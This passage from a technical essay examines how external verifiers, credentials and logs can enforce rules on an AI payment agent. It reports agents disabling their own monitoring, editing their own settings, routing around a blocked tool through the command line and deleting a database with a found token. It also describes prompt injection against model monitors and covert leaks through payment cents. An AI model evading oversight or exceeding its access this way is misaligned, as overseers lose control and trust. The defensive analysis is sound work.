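A verifier can be outside the governed system for one rule and inside it for another. Suppose the verifier runs on a separate machine, but the company lets the agent maintain the list of known accounts because it already handles new suppliers. The agent can then exempt any account from the limit on new accounts by adding it to the list. The verifier could still enforce a $10,000 daily cap on all payments, because that rule does not use the list.

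The same thing happens when an agent may edit the file that contains the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder describe how to look for this weakness by asking whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's current access, whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who is allowed to change them, and so on. For an agent, the operator has to follow this chain until it reaches something the agent cannot affect.

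Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents could write to their own settings files in their most permissive mode, though they did not test whether the products then adopted the changes. Monitoring also needs protection from the agents being monitored. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring, as reported by Reuters and in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent can still help maintain rules if it only proposes edits and someone else approves them before the verifier loads the new file.

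An agent can also start a sub-agent, a second agent that works on part of the task, and tell it to check the first agent's payments. This may catch honest mistakes, but the check is still inside the governed system because the parent agent writes the sub-agent's instructions, chooses what to show it and decides what to do with its answer. Separate permissions would not solve this, and sub-agents often don't have them. In all 45 runs of the tests by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could. To move the check outside, the operator's software would have to start the checking agent, give it fixed instructions and hold each payment until that agent answered.

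With that arrangement, the checker could be a second copy of the same model. The first copy cannot change the second copy's weights or, if the second runs on a separate machine, its instructions. But the first copy could still influence the second through the text in a proposed payment's description field. A program that adds up amounts treats that text only as data, while a language model might follow it as an instruction, and a sentence that misled the first copy may well mislead the second. The agent's proposal could then change how the checker applies the rule. Although the second copy runs outside the agent, using it as the checker adds a language model to the company's trusted base.

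Li and colleagues tested two products that use a model as a permission monitor. Both products failed safely, blocking the action when the monitor's reply was broken or missing. However, both monitors read text from the agent, and one product stored the monitor's decision in a file the agent could write to. The researchers did not try to trick the monitors into approving harmful actions, so the tests do not show how often that would work. The error rate of model-based verifiers is a separate question from where they run.

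A check on one tool fails when another tool can reach the same resource. In the audit, one product's file tool blocked writes outside the assigned folder, but its command-line tool allowed them. With a real model in control, the agent used the command line to write the file in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. A check that covers only some paths can fail in ordinary use, without hostile intent, because an agent trying to finish a task will often try another method when one fails. The payment agent might do the same with a browser already logged in to the bank.

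One answer is to check at a level that every tool has to use. *Kairos* (2026) runs its monitor on the host computer, where data enters and leaves, and checks every event in both directions. This closes the gap between tools, but at that level the monitor can only estimate where a value came from. Nobody can specify in advance everything the user intends, either. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only allow or refuse must therefore err towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

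The payment rule avoids part of this problem because it depends on the amount, the account and the date, and a payment order contains the first two. The company can give the bank credential only to the verifier and remove every other login from the agent's machine. The agent can then propose a payment through its payment tool, a browser or a command line, but the bank will accept only orders the verifier sends.

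## Which rules a check on actions can enforce

Even a check that the agent cannot alter or avoid can enforce only certain kinds of rule. It has a record of the agent's past actions and the action the agent now proposes, but no information about what the agent will do next or what it would have done if an invoice had been different. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules such a check can enforce.

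### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only rules that computer scientists call safety properties.

A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Any breach shows within a finite part of the program's run, and nothing the program does later can repair it. The payment limit is a safety property because the order that takes the total past $10,000 breaks the rule, and good behaviour afterwards does not undo the breach. The term is much broader than "safety" in everyday speech. For example, a rule that every email must begin with a capital letter is also a safety property.

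Let σ be a run, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of actions, and let P be the set of runs that obey a rule. P is a safety property if every σ outside P has a finite beginning σ′ such that no continuation of σ′ is in P.

A liveness property is a rule that something good must eventually happen. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of actions has some continuation in P. An example is "The company must eventually pay every genuine invoice." However long an invoice has waited, the company could still pay it tomorrow, so a monitor can never identify a moment when the company broke the rule.

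Information-flow rules limit what outsiders can learn. Suppose an agent has read a confidential bid, and answers a rival's routine query at nine o'clock if the bid is below $1 million and at ten o'clock otherwise. Each run contains one harmless email. The leak can be detected only by comparing runs with different bids, so a monitor that observes only the current run can't detect it.

In Schneider's proof, a monitor follows a single run, so it can enforce only rules that each run obeys or breaks by itself. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a forbidden stretch on the chance that a later step will put it right. The monitor must also detect any violation within a finite number of steps, because otherwise it never detects it. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

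A payment verifier would normally refuse a bad order and let the agent carry on, instead of shutting it down. According to Schneider, a monitor with this option can enforce no more rules than one that can only shut the agent down. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint from Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a similar result for gates that check an AI agent's tool calls. Such a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate can recognise every acceptable history. This assumes the gate receives correct answers to any factual questions in the rule.

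A gate that refused every payment would also keep the company within its limit. Researchers therefore want a monitor to be not only sound, meaning it lets no breach through, but also transparent, meaning it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the rule.

### The payment rule as an automaton

Schneider writes enforceable rules as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and a list of moves between them, and the monitor halts the program when the automaton has no move for the next action. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no move for sending.

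The payment rule needs a larger memory. Let K be the list of accounts that the company paid before today. For every other account *a*, let T(*a*) be the total sent to it so far today, starting at zero. As worded, the rule counts each new account separately.

| Event | Condition | Decision | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of *v* to account *a* | *a* is in K | Allow | None |
| Payment of *v* to account *a* | *a* is not in K, and T(*a*) + *v* is at most $10,000 | Allow | Add *v* to T(*a*) |
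| Payment of *v* to account *a* | *a* is not in K, T(*a*) + *v* is above $10,000, and the order has a valid signature | Allow | Add *v* to T(*a*) |
| Payment of *v* to account *a* | *a* is not in K, T(*a*) + *v* is above $10,000, and the order has no valid signature | Refuse | None |
| Midnight | None | None possible | Add today's paid accounts to K and set every total to zero |

Suppose the agent proposes sending $6,000 to a new account and, an hour later, another $6,000 to the same account, both without a signature. When the first order arrives, T(*a*) is zero, so the sum is $6,000, and the automaton allows the payment and stores the new total. The second order would bring the sum to $12,000, so the automaton refuses it. The total stays at $6,000, and the agent could still send $4,000 that day.

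The two orders can be identical in every field. Any check without memory gives the same answer to the same input, so it must either allow both orders, which breaks the rule, or refuse both, which blocks a payment that the rule permits.

The timing of changes to the memory also matters. If the automaton added the account to K straight after the first payment, the second would pass as a payment to a known account.

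Writing the rule this way settles questions that the English sentence leaves open. In the table, signed payments count towards the total, so once a signed payment takes an account's total past $10,000, every further payment to it that day needs a signature. The company might have meant to exclude signed payments. Schneider warns that matching a formal rule to an informal one can require detailed knowledge of the system.

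Some safety properties need a memory that grows without limit, but Schneider expected the rules that matter in practice to need only modest storage. Ray enforces a rule very close to the company's, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, using a trusted clock and one running total per recipient per day. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing rules on agents, finds that current runtime monitors give guarantees over only one step or a short horizon, so an operator with a daily limit should check that a product keeps the total for the whole day.

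### Holding actions back and adding others

A monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce more rules than one that can only allow or refuse actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes such monitors, known as edit automata. The monitor holds an action back while the program continues as if the action had succeeded. If later actions complete a valid sequence, the monitor releases the whole sequence together. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

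Suppose the company also requires every payment to have a matching entry in its accounts, which the agent writes after the payment. The run breaks this rule when the payment is made and complies again once the entry is written, so the rule is not a safety property. Ray uses a similar example, in which a confirmation must follow every payment, to show what a gate cannot do. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but refusing the payment may block a run that would have complied. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent writes the entry and then release both, so no payment goes out without an entry.

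Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether a given finite run is valid and that doing nothing counts as valid. Under a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments are valid. These properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties, such as a rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

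A rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens falls outside this class. A program could obey the rule while always opening the next file before closing the previous one. Some file would then always be open, so a monitor that held back the program's actions until every file was closed would never release any of them.

The method also depends on being able to delay the action. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. The company's accounts could cause the same problem if each entry has to include the bank's transaction number. The agent could not write the entry until the bank had the payment, but the monitor would hold the payment until it received the entry. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have. The payment verifier has the bank credential, so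 it could insert payments, but a faulty verifier could then send payments that nobody had proposed.

### Actions that a monitor can only observe

The automaton can block a payment, but it can't prevent midnight from arriving. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this difference into the theory by separating controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

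A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids any login for at least three units of time after a failure. It can't prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can refuse the login. Another rule might require a delivery within three units of time after each request, unless the system stops. This is a safety property like the first rule, because a missed deadline shows at a definite moment and can't be repaired. But the monitor can't enforce it, because the rule is broken by the passing of time, which the monitor can't stop.

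Schneider had already noticed that real-time deadlines escape a monitor's control, which is why the original result says "at most". Basin and colleagues replaced it with conditions that are both necessary and sufficient:

- Any breach must come from an action that the monitor can prevent.
- A program must be able to decide whether a finite run could still be part of a valid one.
- The empty run must obey the rule.

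The payment limit meets all of these conditions, because the totals reset at midnight, which never causes a breach. The company could also forbid payments to a supplier for three days after the supplier's bank details change, to give staff time to spot a fraudulent request. If a trusted source reports each change, the verifier only has to observe it and refuse payments for three days.

The company could not use refusals to enforce a rule that it must pay every approved invoice within 30 days, because if the agent does nothing, the verifier has nothing to refuse. The verifier can still expose the violation by recording on day 31 that the deadline has passed. A verifier that could insert payments could pay the invoice itself on day 30, if the company had given it the payment details and the account held enough money.

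People's actions can cause the same problem. Suppose the company's limit also covered payments that employees make directly on the bank's website. The verifier allows the agent to send $6,000 to a new account, and an employee then sends another $6,000 to the same account. The verifier might detect the second payment in the bank's records, but too late to stop it. The company would have to apply the limit only to the agent's payments or send employees' payments through the verifier too.

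### The argument from Rice's theorem

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues from Rice's theorem that most current ways of controlling AI agents fail. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs' effects comply with a given policy and others' don't, so the theorem applies to compliance. McCann proposes letting programs compute freely but produce effects only by submitting a declared action, a piece of structured data that a boundary accepts or refuses. The boundary then has to check only the data.

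The first half of the argument is correct. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it would ever exceed the payment limit. If we take a program that makes no payments and add a last line that sends $50,000 to a new account, the new program breaks the limit exactly when the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

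*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) had already compared the rules that different kinds of enforcement can handle. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), the 2006 paper equated the rules enforceable by analysing a program before it runs with those that an algorithm can decide.

A monitor can enforce some properties while a program is running even though they are undecidable in advance. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property. No algorithm can determine in advance, for an arbitrary program, whether this holds on every possible input. But a simple counter can keep any program within the limit by refusing any refund that would exceed it, provided that every refund passes through the counter. This requires no prediction, because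 the counter checks each refund after the program has proposed it.

McCann claims that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy. This is true only if the monitor has to decide before the program proposes the action. Schneider's monitors work with arbitrary programs because they wait for the proposal. McCann comes close to accepting this but calls a monitor that can block effects a "governance boundary" instead of a monitor, so much of the disagreement is about what to call such a check.

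McCann also applies the theorem to filters that judge a model's text and to models that criticise their own answers. The theorem fits poorly here because it concerns what programs do across all inputs, while a filter judges one finite piece of text. McCann's better reason, given elsewhere in the paper, is that nobody has an exact definition of a word such as "harmful".

A declared action is easier to judge only if the declaration includes everything needed to apply the rule. "Pay $6,000 to this account" is enough for the payment rule, but "Run this script" is not, because the script is itself an arbitrary program. *Tether* (2026), which describes a system that enforces rules on the observed effects of an agent's actions, notes that simpler checks can miss a network call made inside a Python script. The company would have to check the script's effects as they occur or block every route from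 the script to the bank.

Rules can also become too complex to analyse. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that can rise and fall, and may test whether they are zero, no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether it would ever forbid anything. Checking each action against such rules can still be easy. The daily cap avoids the problem because its totals only rise within a day and the rule compares them with a fixed amount.

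McCann, who works for the company Mashin, argues for a particular architecture in this preprint and reports that a computer has checked 454 theorems in a companion paper. That makes errors in those proofs unlikely, but it does not extend Rice's theorem to monitors that check one action at a time. McCann also excludes agents' intentions from the paper's claims. The advice that remains useful is to put the check where the program proposes an effect, which security engineers have recommended since the 1970s.

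### Rules that stay out of reach

The company would probably like a rule that lets the agent pay only when it is honestly settling a genuine invoice. But the verifier cannot detect honesty from a payment order, so it must treat an honest order and a fraudulent one the same way if their contents and histories match.

Ray measured a related problem using tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. When the judges also saw the context, a language model with three billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as more suspicious in about 56% of pairs, and one with seven billion did so in about 97%, with ties counted as half. More context can therefore help a great deal,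 but the check then depends on a judgement that is sometimes wrong, so it has an error rate instead of a guarantee. A person who knows the supplier may judge better, but can also be wrong.

The company can neither prevent nor expose a breach of a duty with no deadline, such as "resolve every dispute with a supplier eventually", because no record can ever prove one. The company can add a deadline, which makes breaches visible but also forbids late resolutions that the original rule allowed. It can also make the duty a condition of something else, for example by holding new orders to a supplier until the agent has resolved the dispute, though the agent may still never resolve it.

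Some harms build up from actions that are each permitted. An agent could send $9,000 to each of ten new accounts in one day, for a total of $90,000. It could also send $1 to a new account on Monday and $50,000 on Tuesday, when the account is no longer new. The automaton correctly allows all of these payments. A better rule could stop both schemes by capping the total sent to all new accounts and lengthening the time before an account counts as known. A monitor with enough memory could enforce that rule, so the weakness is in the rule the company originally wrote.

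Information leaks are harder to prevent, because no rule about a single run describes them exactly. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which excludes all leaks but also forbids some harmless runs. For example, an agent that has read a confidential bid could encode it in the cents of its next few payments, all well below the limit. The company could close that channel by refusing every payment the agent proposes after reading the bid, but this would also delay legitimate payments.

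## The separate verifier process

A verifier can enforce a rule only if the action cannot happen without its approval. Designers therefore split each action among three programs. The governed system proposes the action, the verifier decides whether the rule allows it, and an executor carries it out only if the verifier approves.

### From proposal to payment

Suppose the payment agent has read an invoice for $6,000 from a supplier that the company has never paid. The payment then goes through five steps:

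1. The agent sends the verifier a proposal with fixed fields for the account, the amount and the invoice number.
2. The verifier collects the other facts that the rule needs. It looks up the account in the company's payment records, reads the day's total from its own memory and takes the date from a trusted clock.
3. The verifier applies the rule. The account is new and its total would rise from zero to $6,000, so the verifier allows the payment. If the total would pass $10,000, the verifier would refuse the payment or send it to the named employee for a signature.
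4. The verifier signs an approval that contains the exact account and amount.
5. The executor checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used this approval before, and sends the order to the bank with the company's credential.

If the approval did not contain the exact order, the agent could get a payment to a real supplier approved and then send the money to another account. If approvals worked more than once, the agent could use one approval for $6,000 twice and send $12,000.

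The rule can also fail when two proposals arrive at the same moment, each for $6,000 to the same new account. If the verifier reads the account's total for both before updating it for either, each looks like the first payment of the day and both go through. The verifier has to finish one proposal for an account before starting the next, and count the money when it approves a payment, without waiting for the bank to confirm. Rhodes and Kang (2026) similarly require a definite order between any two actions that change the same resource, in *Proof of Execution*, a paper from the company AlphaBitCore.

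### Exclusive credentials

In earlier versions of the payment example, the verifier held the bank credential. Moving the credential to a separate executor keeps it away from the program that has to read whatever the agent sends. Keeping credentials from the agent is even more important. An agent with its own bank login can pay even after the verifier refuses, so the verifier's decisions are only advisory. If the executor has the only credential, the agent needs the verifier's approval to pay, because the bank will reject orders from anywhere else.

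Rhodes and Kang prove a similar result about records. They assume that lasting changes require the executor's credential, and that the executor must get a sealed acknowledgement from a recorder before each change. If nobody can forge the acknowledgement, every lasting change is recorded before it is made. The same reasoning applies to approvals. If the bank accepts only the executor's credential and the executor acts only on approvals, every payment has an approval.

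The argument fails if the agent can find even one spare credential. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The company should ask the bank for a list of every login and key that can move money, because the company's own list will leave out any it has forgotten.

Rhodes and Kang include this risk in a formula. They show that the probability of a run passing all their checks while breaking one of their guarantees is at most

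δ + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

Here δ is the chance that an attacker breaks the cryptography, ε₁ is the chance that an effect escapes the record (through a leaked credential, for example), ε₂ is the chance that an undeclared input influenced the run, and ε₃ is the chance that the recorder's clock runs out of order. Good cryptography makes δ negligible but does not reduce the other terms. If a leaked credential gives a payment a 1% chance of escaping the record, the formula cannot be used to guarantee a failure rate below 1%. The paper gives no values for these terms, which depend on how well each operator manages its credentials and equipment.

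### Where the verifier gets its facts

Suppose the proposal had a field called "new account", and the verifier accepted whatever the agent wrote there. The verifier would then be checking the agent's description of the payment. If a fraudster had misled the agent, the agent would describe the fraudster's account as an old one, and the verifier would correctly apply the rule to a false statement.

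In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a verifier for an agent that reads sensor data and repair manuals and then orders maintenance for industrial machines. An attacker could plant text in a manual that makes the agent order an urgent repair for a healthy machine. A permissions check would allow the order because it would use a permitted tool in a permitted way. Without using any text from the manuals, the verifier estimates the machine's remaining life from the sensor data and applies a fixed policy to work out the right urgency. It rejects any order with a different urgency.

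An attacker might also tamper with the sensor data, so a second check compares each new estimate of remaining life with the machine's own history. Remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. In tests on a standard set of engine data, planted text never changed the urgency of an order, and a sensor attack succeeded 12% of the time. Against an agent with only a defensive prompt, planted text succeeded 29% of the time and the sensor attack 54%. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that the zero rate for planted text follows from the design. They also found that planted text can corrupt other fields of the order without changing its urgency. The verifier misses these attacks because it has no independent source for those fields.

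In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) studied agents that configure a computer network's routers. The agents can't declare their own work finished. Trusted software sends fixed queries to the routers and collects the answers in a dossier. It records where and when it got each answer, because even genuine facts can come from the wrong place or be out of date. A gate then checks the dossier against fixed rules.

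The researchers prepared 27 dossiers whose contents looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to another query or predated a change in the network. A check of the contents alone accepted all 27, while the gate rejected them all. In nine cases the network had developed a fault since the observation. The result depends on the routers answering truthfully, because a compromised router could send a false answer with the right origin and date.

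The payment verifier can check with the bank whether an account is new, but yesterday's copy of the bank's records won't show a change made this morning. It can also compare an invoice with a purchase order, but this helps only if the agent can't create purchase orders.

### Fixed rules

The simplest verifier applies rules that a person has written in advance. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Omega, a platform for running agents on rented servers. Omega's policy engine runs outside the agent's context and checks every message to a tool or another agent before it is sent. A rule can limit which tools an agent uses, what values it sends and how often it calls a tool, so a shopping agent could be allowed to buy only one guitar.

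In tests with planted instructions, five kinds of attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a reply from the model. But Bodea and colleagues wrote each policy with the attack in mind. One policy only asked the user to confirm a money transfer, so it stops the attack only if the user notices the wrong amount.

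Omega also comes with a formal proof that a remote user can confirm a result came from a genuine copy of Omega. The proof does not show that the policy engine makes correct decisions. The design relies on hardware privilege levels to keep agents away from the engine, but the tested prototype did not have them. The experiments therefore measured how well the rules work when an agent does not interfere with the engine.

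*Tether* proves properties of the rules themselves. Its verifier handles shell commands, including those that start scripts. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic. From these records it infers simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file". The changes become permanent only if the policy allows every action.

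The verifier also keeps labels on files. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report and then runs the same upload command again. The verifier allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the confidential label moved with the data.

The researchers wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties of its 24 rules. One is that if the agent's context holds no secret data at the start, data labelled secret never reaches it, however long the run. The proofs cover the inferred actions, but not the step that infers them from a command's behaviour. If that step fails to detect a copy, the policy will apply the wrong label. The researchers tested the step with randomly generated scripts and with a model told to get past it. An early version let 40% of the model's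 attacks through, partly because it missed hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, none of the model's attacks succeeded.

They also replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks and compared the system with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command.

| Verifier | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
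|---|---:|---:|
| *Tether* | 344 | 74 |
| Auto Mode with its usual rules | 315 | 155 |
| Auto Mode with the other system's policy in its instructions | 307 | 55 |

The model did not apply the written policy consistently, and it missed attacks hidden inside scripts. But the perfect score in the first row probably overstates how well the rule-based system works, because the researchers improved the policy by running it on the same collections and counted only runs whose actions the system can follow. They left out attacks such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent may edit, which a rule about the movement of data cannot detect.

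### Proofs and certificates from the proposer

A verifier can also leave the hard work to the proposer. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, in which the sender of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the receiver's safety rule. The receiver checks the proof with a small program. Finding a proof can be very difficult, but checking one is mechanical, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one.

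The receiver doesn't have to trust the sender, because a false proof fails the check. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It rejects every program that arrives without a valid proof, including some safe ones. The work on *Tether* also separated finding proofs from checking them. A language model wrote the Lean proofs and Lean's small checker tested them, so a mistake by the model could waste time but could not make a false statement pass.

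An agent that writes a payment script could attach a proof that the script never sends more than $10,000. No proof can establish that an account belongs to a particular supplier, because that is a fact about the world. The agent would need a certificate for that, such as a statement of the account holder's name signed by the supplier's bank. The agent can deliver the certificate but can't forge it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a signature identifies the issuer and reveals any changes made after signing, but does not show that the issuer told the truth. The certificate must also name the account in the proposal and be recent, or the agent could reuse one from another payment.

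*Proof of Execution* describes a system in which a gateway decides whether to allow each action while the agent works. Afterwards, a validator checks the record of the run against a contract that lists what the agent may do, and issues a signed certificate if everything matches. The agent itself supplies no proof. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a harmful run will still receive a valid certificate if the contract permits the harm.

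Their prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds both to a minimal run, which went from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, and to a batch of 50 parallel runs, which went from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds. These figures come from one computer and a fairly simple policy, so a large deployment could be slower. The added time would still be short compared with the seconds a model often takes to reply.

### A second model as verifier

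Fixed rules can't recognise an invoice that merely looks odd, but a second language model can read the whole invoice and might notice a defect that nobody wrote a rule for. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with their network dossiers.

They began with six clean dossiers from successful tasks and made four altered versions of each, for a total of 24. Every altered version had one visible defect:

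- an out-of-date snapshot
- output from a command that the task had not declared
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device

All 24 dossiers passed the gate, whose rules did not cover these defects. Two model verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, then judged every dossier three times. The researchers hid the labels, shuffled the order and kept each judgement separate from the others.

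Both models accepted all six clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. A program that approved everything would have scored the same. A rule-based checker accepted the clean dossiers and rejected all the altered ones, but the researchers had written it to catch exactly these four defects, so its success is weak evidence that it would catch defects nobody has foreseen.

The experiment is small, with altered dossiers made from only six originals. Repeating a judgement shows that a model is consistent, not that it is right. Even with 24 unrelated cases, a verifier that caught one defect in ten would miss all of them about 8% of the time. Both models also predate the current generation, and a stronger model might do better. The result still counts against relying on these models to catch defects that the rules don't cover, since they missed exactly that kind of defect.

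The two models also agreed in every case. Agreement between verifiers is reassuring only if their errors are independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how independent the errors are when models judge other models' answers. Across ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where zero would mean no linear relationship and one identical errors. They calculate that the ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

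A standard formula gives the same figure. If *n* judges have equal error rates and each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is about 4.8. A company that added a hundred more judges of the same sort would never get the value of five independent ones.

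Choosing better models does not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that are individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. A second copy of the payment agent's model is therefore a particularly poor choice of verifier. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models, which are cheaper and faster at marking work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when the researchers gave them more computation. The study covers only two decision models and can't separate the possible causes, which include shared training and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct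 marks.

None of these three studies tested verifiers that approve an agent's actions while somebody attacks them. An attacker would look for mistakes the models share, so their errors could be more correlated during an attack. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find shared errors. The company could mix its own fake invoices into the real ones and count how many both the agent and the verifier miss.

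### False refusals and held actions

A strict verifier also blocks some harmless work. In the coding tests, the verifier in *Tether* blocked 74 harmless runs, or 4.7% of them. In 17 of the 74, the agent had searched through every file on the computer, including secret ones, and the verifier had to assume that it had read them. In another 50, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and the paper defends blocking those runs.

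Because attacks are rare, a verifier that blocks 4.7% of harmless runs would be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is an attack and the verifier catches every one. Among 1,000 runs it would block one attack and about 47 harmless runs, so only about one refusal in 48 would be justified.

Arunkumar and colleagues observe that operators switch monitoring off because of false alarms. Their design lets the operator set a limit on the average share of a healthy machine's readings that the monitor escalates. With the limit set at 5%, it escalated 2.7% in tests. The method needs complete histories from at least 19 healthy machines similar to those in use. Because the limit applies to the average across machines, one machine could still cause far more alarms than the rest.

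*Kairos* shows that a strict verifier can prevent an agent from completing many harmless tasks. Its policy allows an action if the important values, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source. When the verifier refused all other actions, the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks in AgentDojo. When the verifier could postpone its decision, the agent completed 85.1%, about the same as with no defence.

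The system postpones a decision much as an edit automaton does, by storing file changes in a temporary layer and answering held requests with a stand-in reply. Suppose a coding agent follows an online guide and tries to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many legitimate guides include this step, so the verifier can't tell yet whether the script is harmful. It holds the change and lets the agent continue. Later the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The verifier refuses that request under its policy and now has good reason to discard the script as well.

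A person or a second model makes the postponed decisions, but can never release an action that the policy has refused. The researchers argue that, whatever this judge decides, every effect passes the monitor, none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees require that the isolation works and that the agent has no other route out. They don't cover whether the judge releases the right actions, which has to be measured. With a model as the judge, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% with no defence. The rate was 8.8% against an attacker who kept rewriting the planted text. These tests used simulated tools, so they did not test the real boundary between the agent and the computer.

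The system still has to decide immediately when the agent needs the result, as with a request for a web page. Agents also do worse as more of their actions are held. On a set of open-ended tasks under attack, agents that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their usual success, while those with two or more kept 62%.

Other systems let actions go ahead, then reverse them by restoring a saved copy or running a second action that compensates. This suits file changes better than payments. But payments are easy to hold, because the agent can prepare the next invoice without waiting for the bank. The company could hold every first payment to a new account until the end of the day. A mistaken hold would then delay the payment by a few hours, which would matter only if the supplier needed the money sooner.

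## The log the governed system cannot write to

A verifier can approve a payment that breaks the rule, perhaps because its list of accounts is out of date or an engineer wrote the rule incorrectly. The company then needs to find out what happened, and the agent's own explanation is poor evidence. A log that the agent cannot write to is better evidence, provided the company knows what the log guarantees.

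### Four separate properties

People often call a log "secure" or "immutable" when it has only one or two of these properties:

| Property | Meaning for the payment log | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate writing | The agent cannot add, edit or delete entries | Accounts and permissions, as for a verifier |
| Immutability | Nobody can alter an entry | Storage that accepts each entry only once, or paper |
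| Tamper evidence | Anyone who alters an entry leaves a detectable sign | Hashes, and somebody who checks them |
| Completeness | Every payment order has an entry | Control over every route to the bank |

A log can have one of these properties without the others. If only the executor can write to an ordinary database, the agent can't change the entries, but an administrator could still edit them without leaving a trace. An agent could also keep a tamper-evident log of its own payments but leave out the ones it wanted to hide.

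Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. A log implemented purely in software can therefore be tamper-evident at most, even if its vendor calls it immutable.

### Who writes the entry

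The best component to write the log is the one that carries out the action. In the payment example this is the executor, because it holds the only bank credential, sends each order and receives the bank's reply. The verifier should record its own refusals, since refused orders never reach the executor.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Aegis that works this way. Aegis sits between the model's tool call and the software that would run it. For each call, it records the tool's name, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person.

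A log that an agent cannot write to can still depend on the agent for its contents. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their computers. In Zhang's system, PunkGo, only a trusted program called the kernel can add log entries. But the agent runs commands outside the kernel, then reports the results with hashes that identify each command's input and output. The kernel checks the format of each report, but not whether the command ran or whether the hashes refer to anything real.

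In the payment example, this would be like letting the agent pay the bank itself and then tell the log what it had paid. Zhang chose this deliberately and says the value lies in a lasting record of who claimed what, when and with what authority. Such a record would help in a dispute between people who stand by their claims, but it gives much less protection against an agent that a fraudster has misled.

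### A hash chain with three entries

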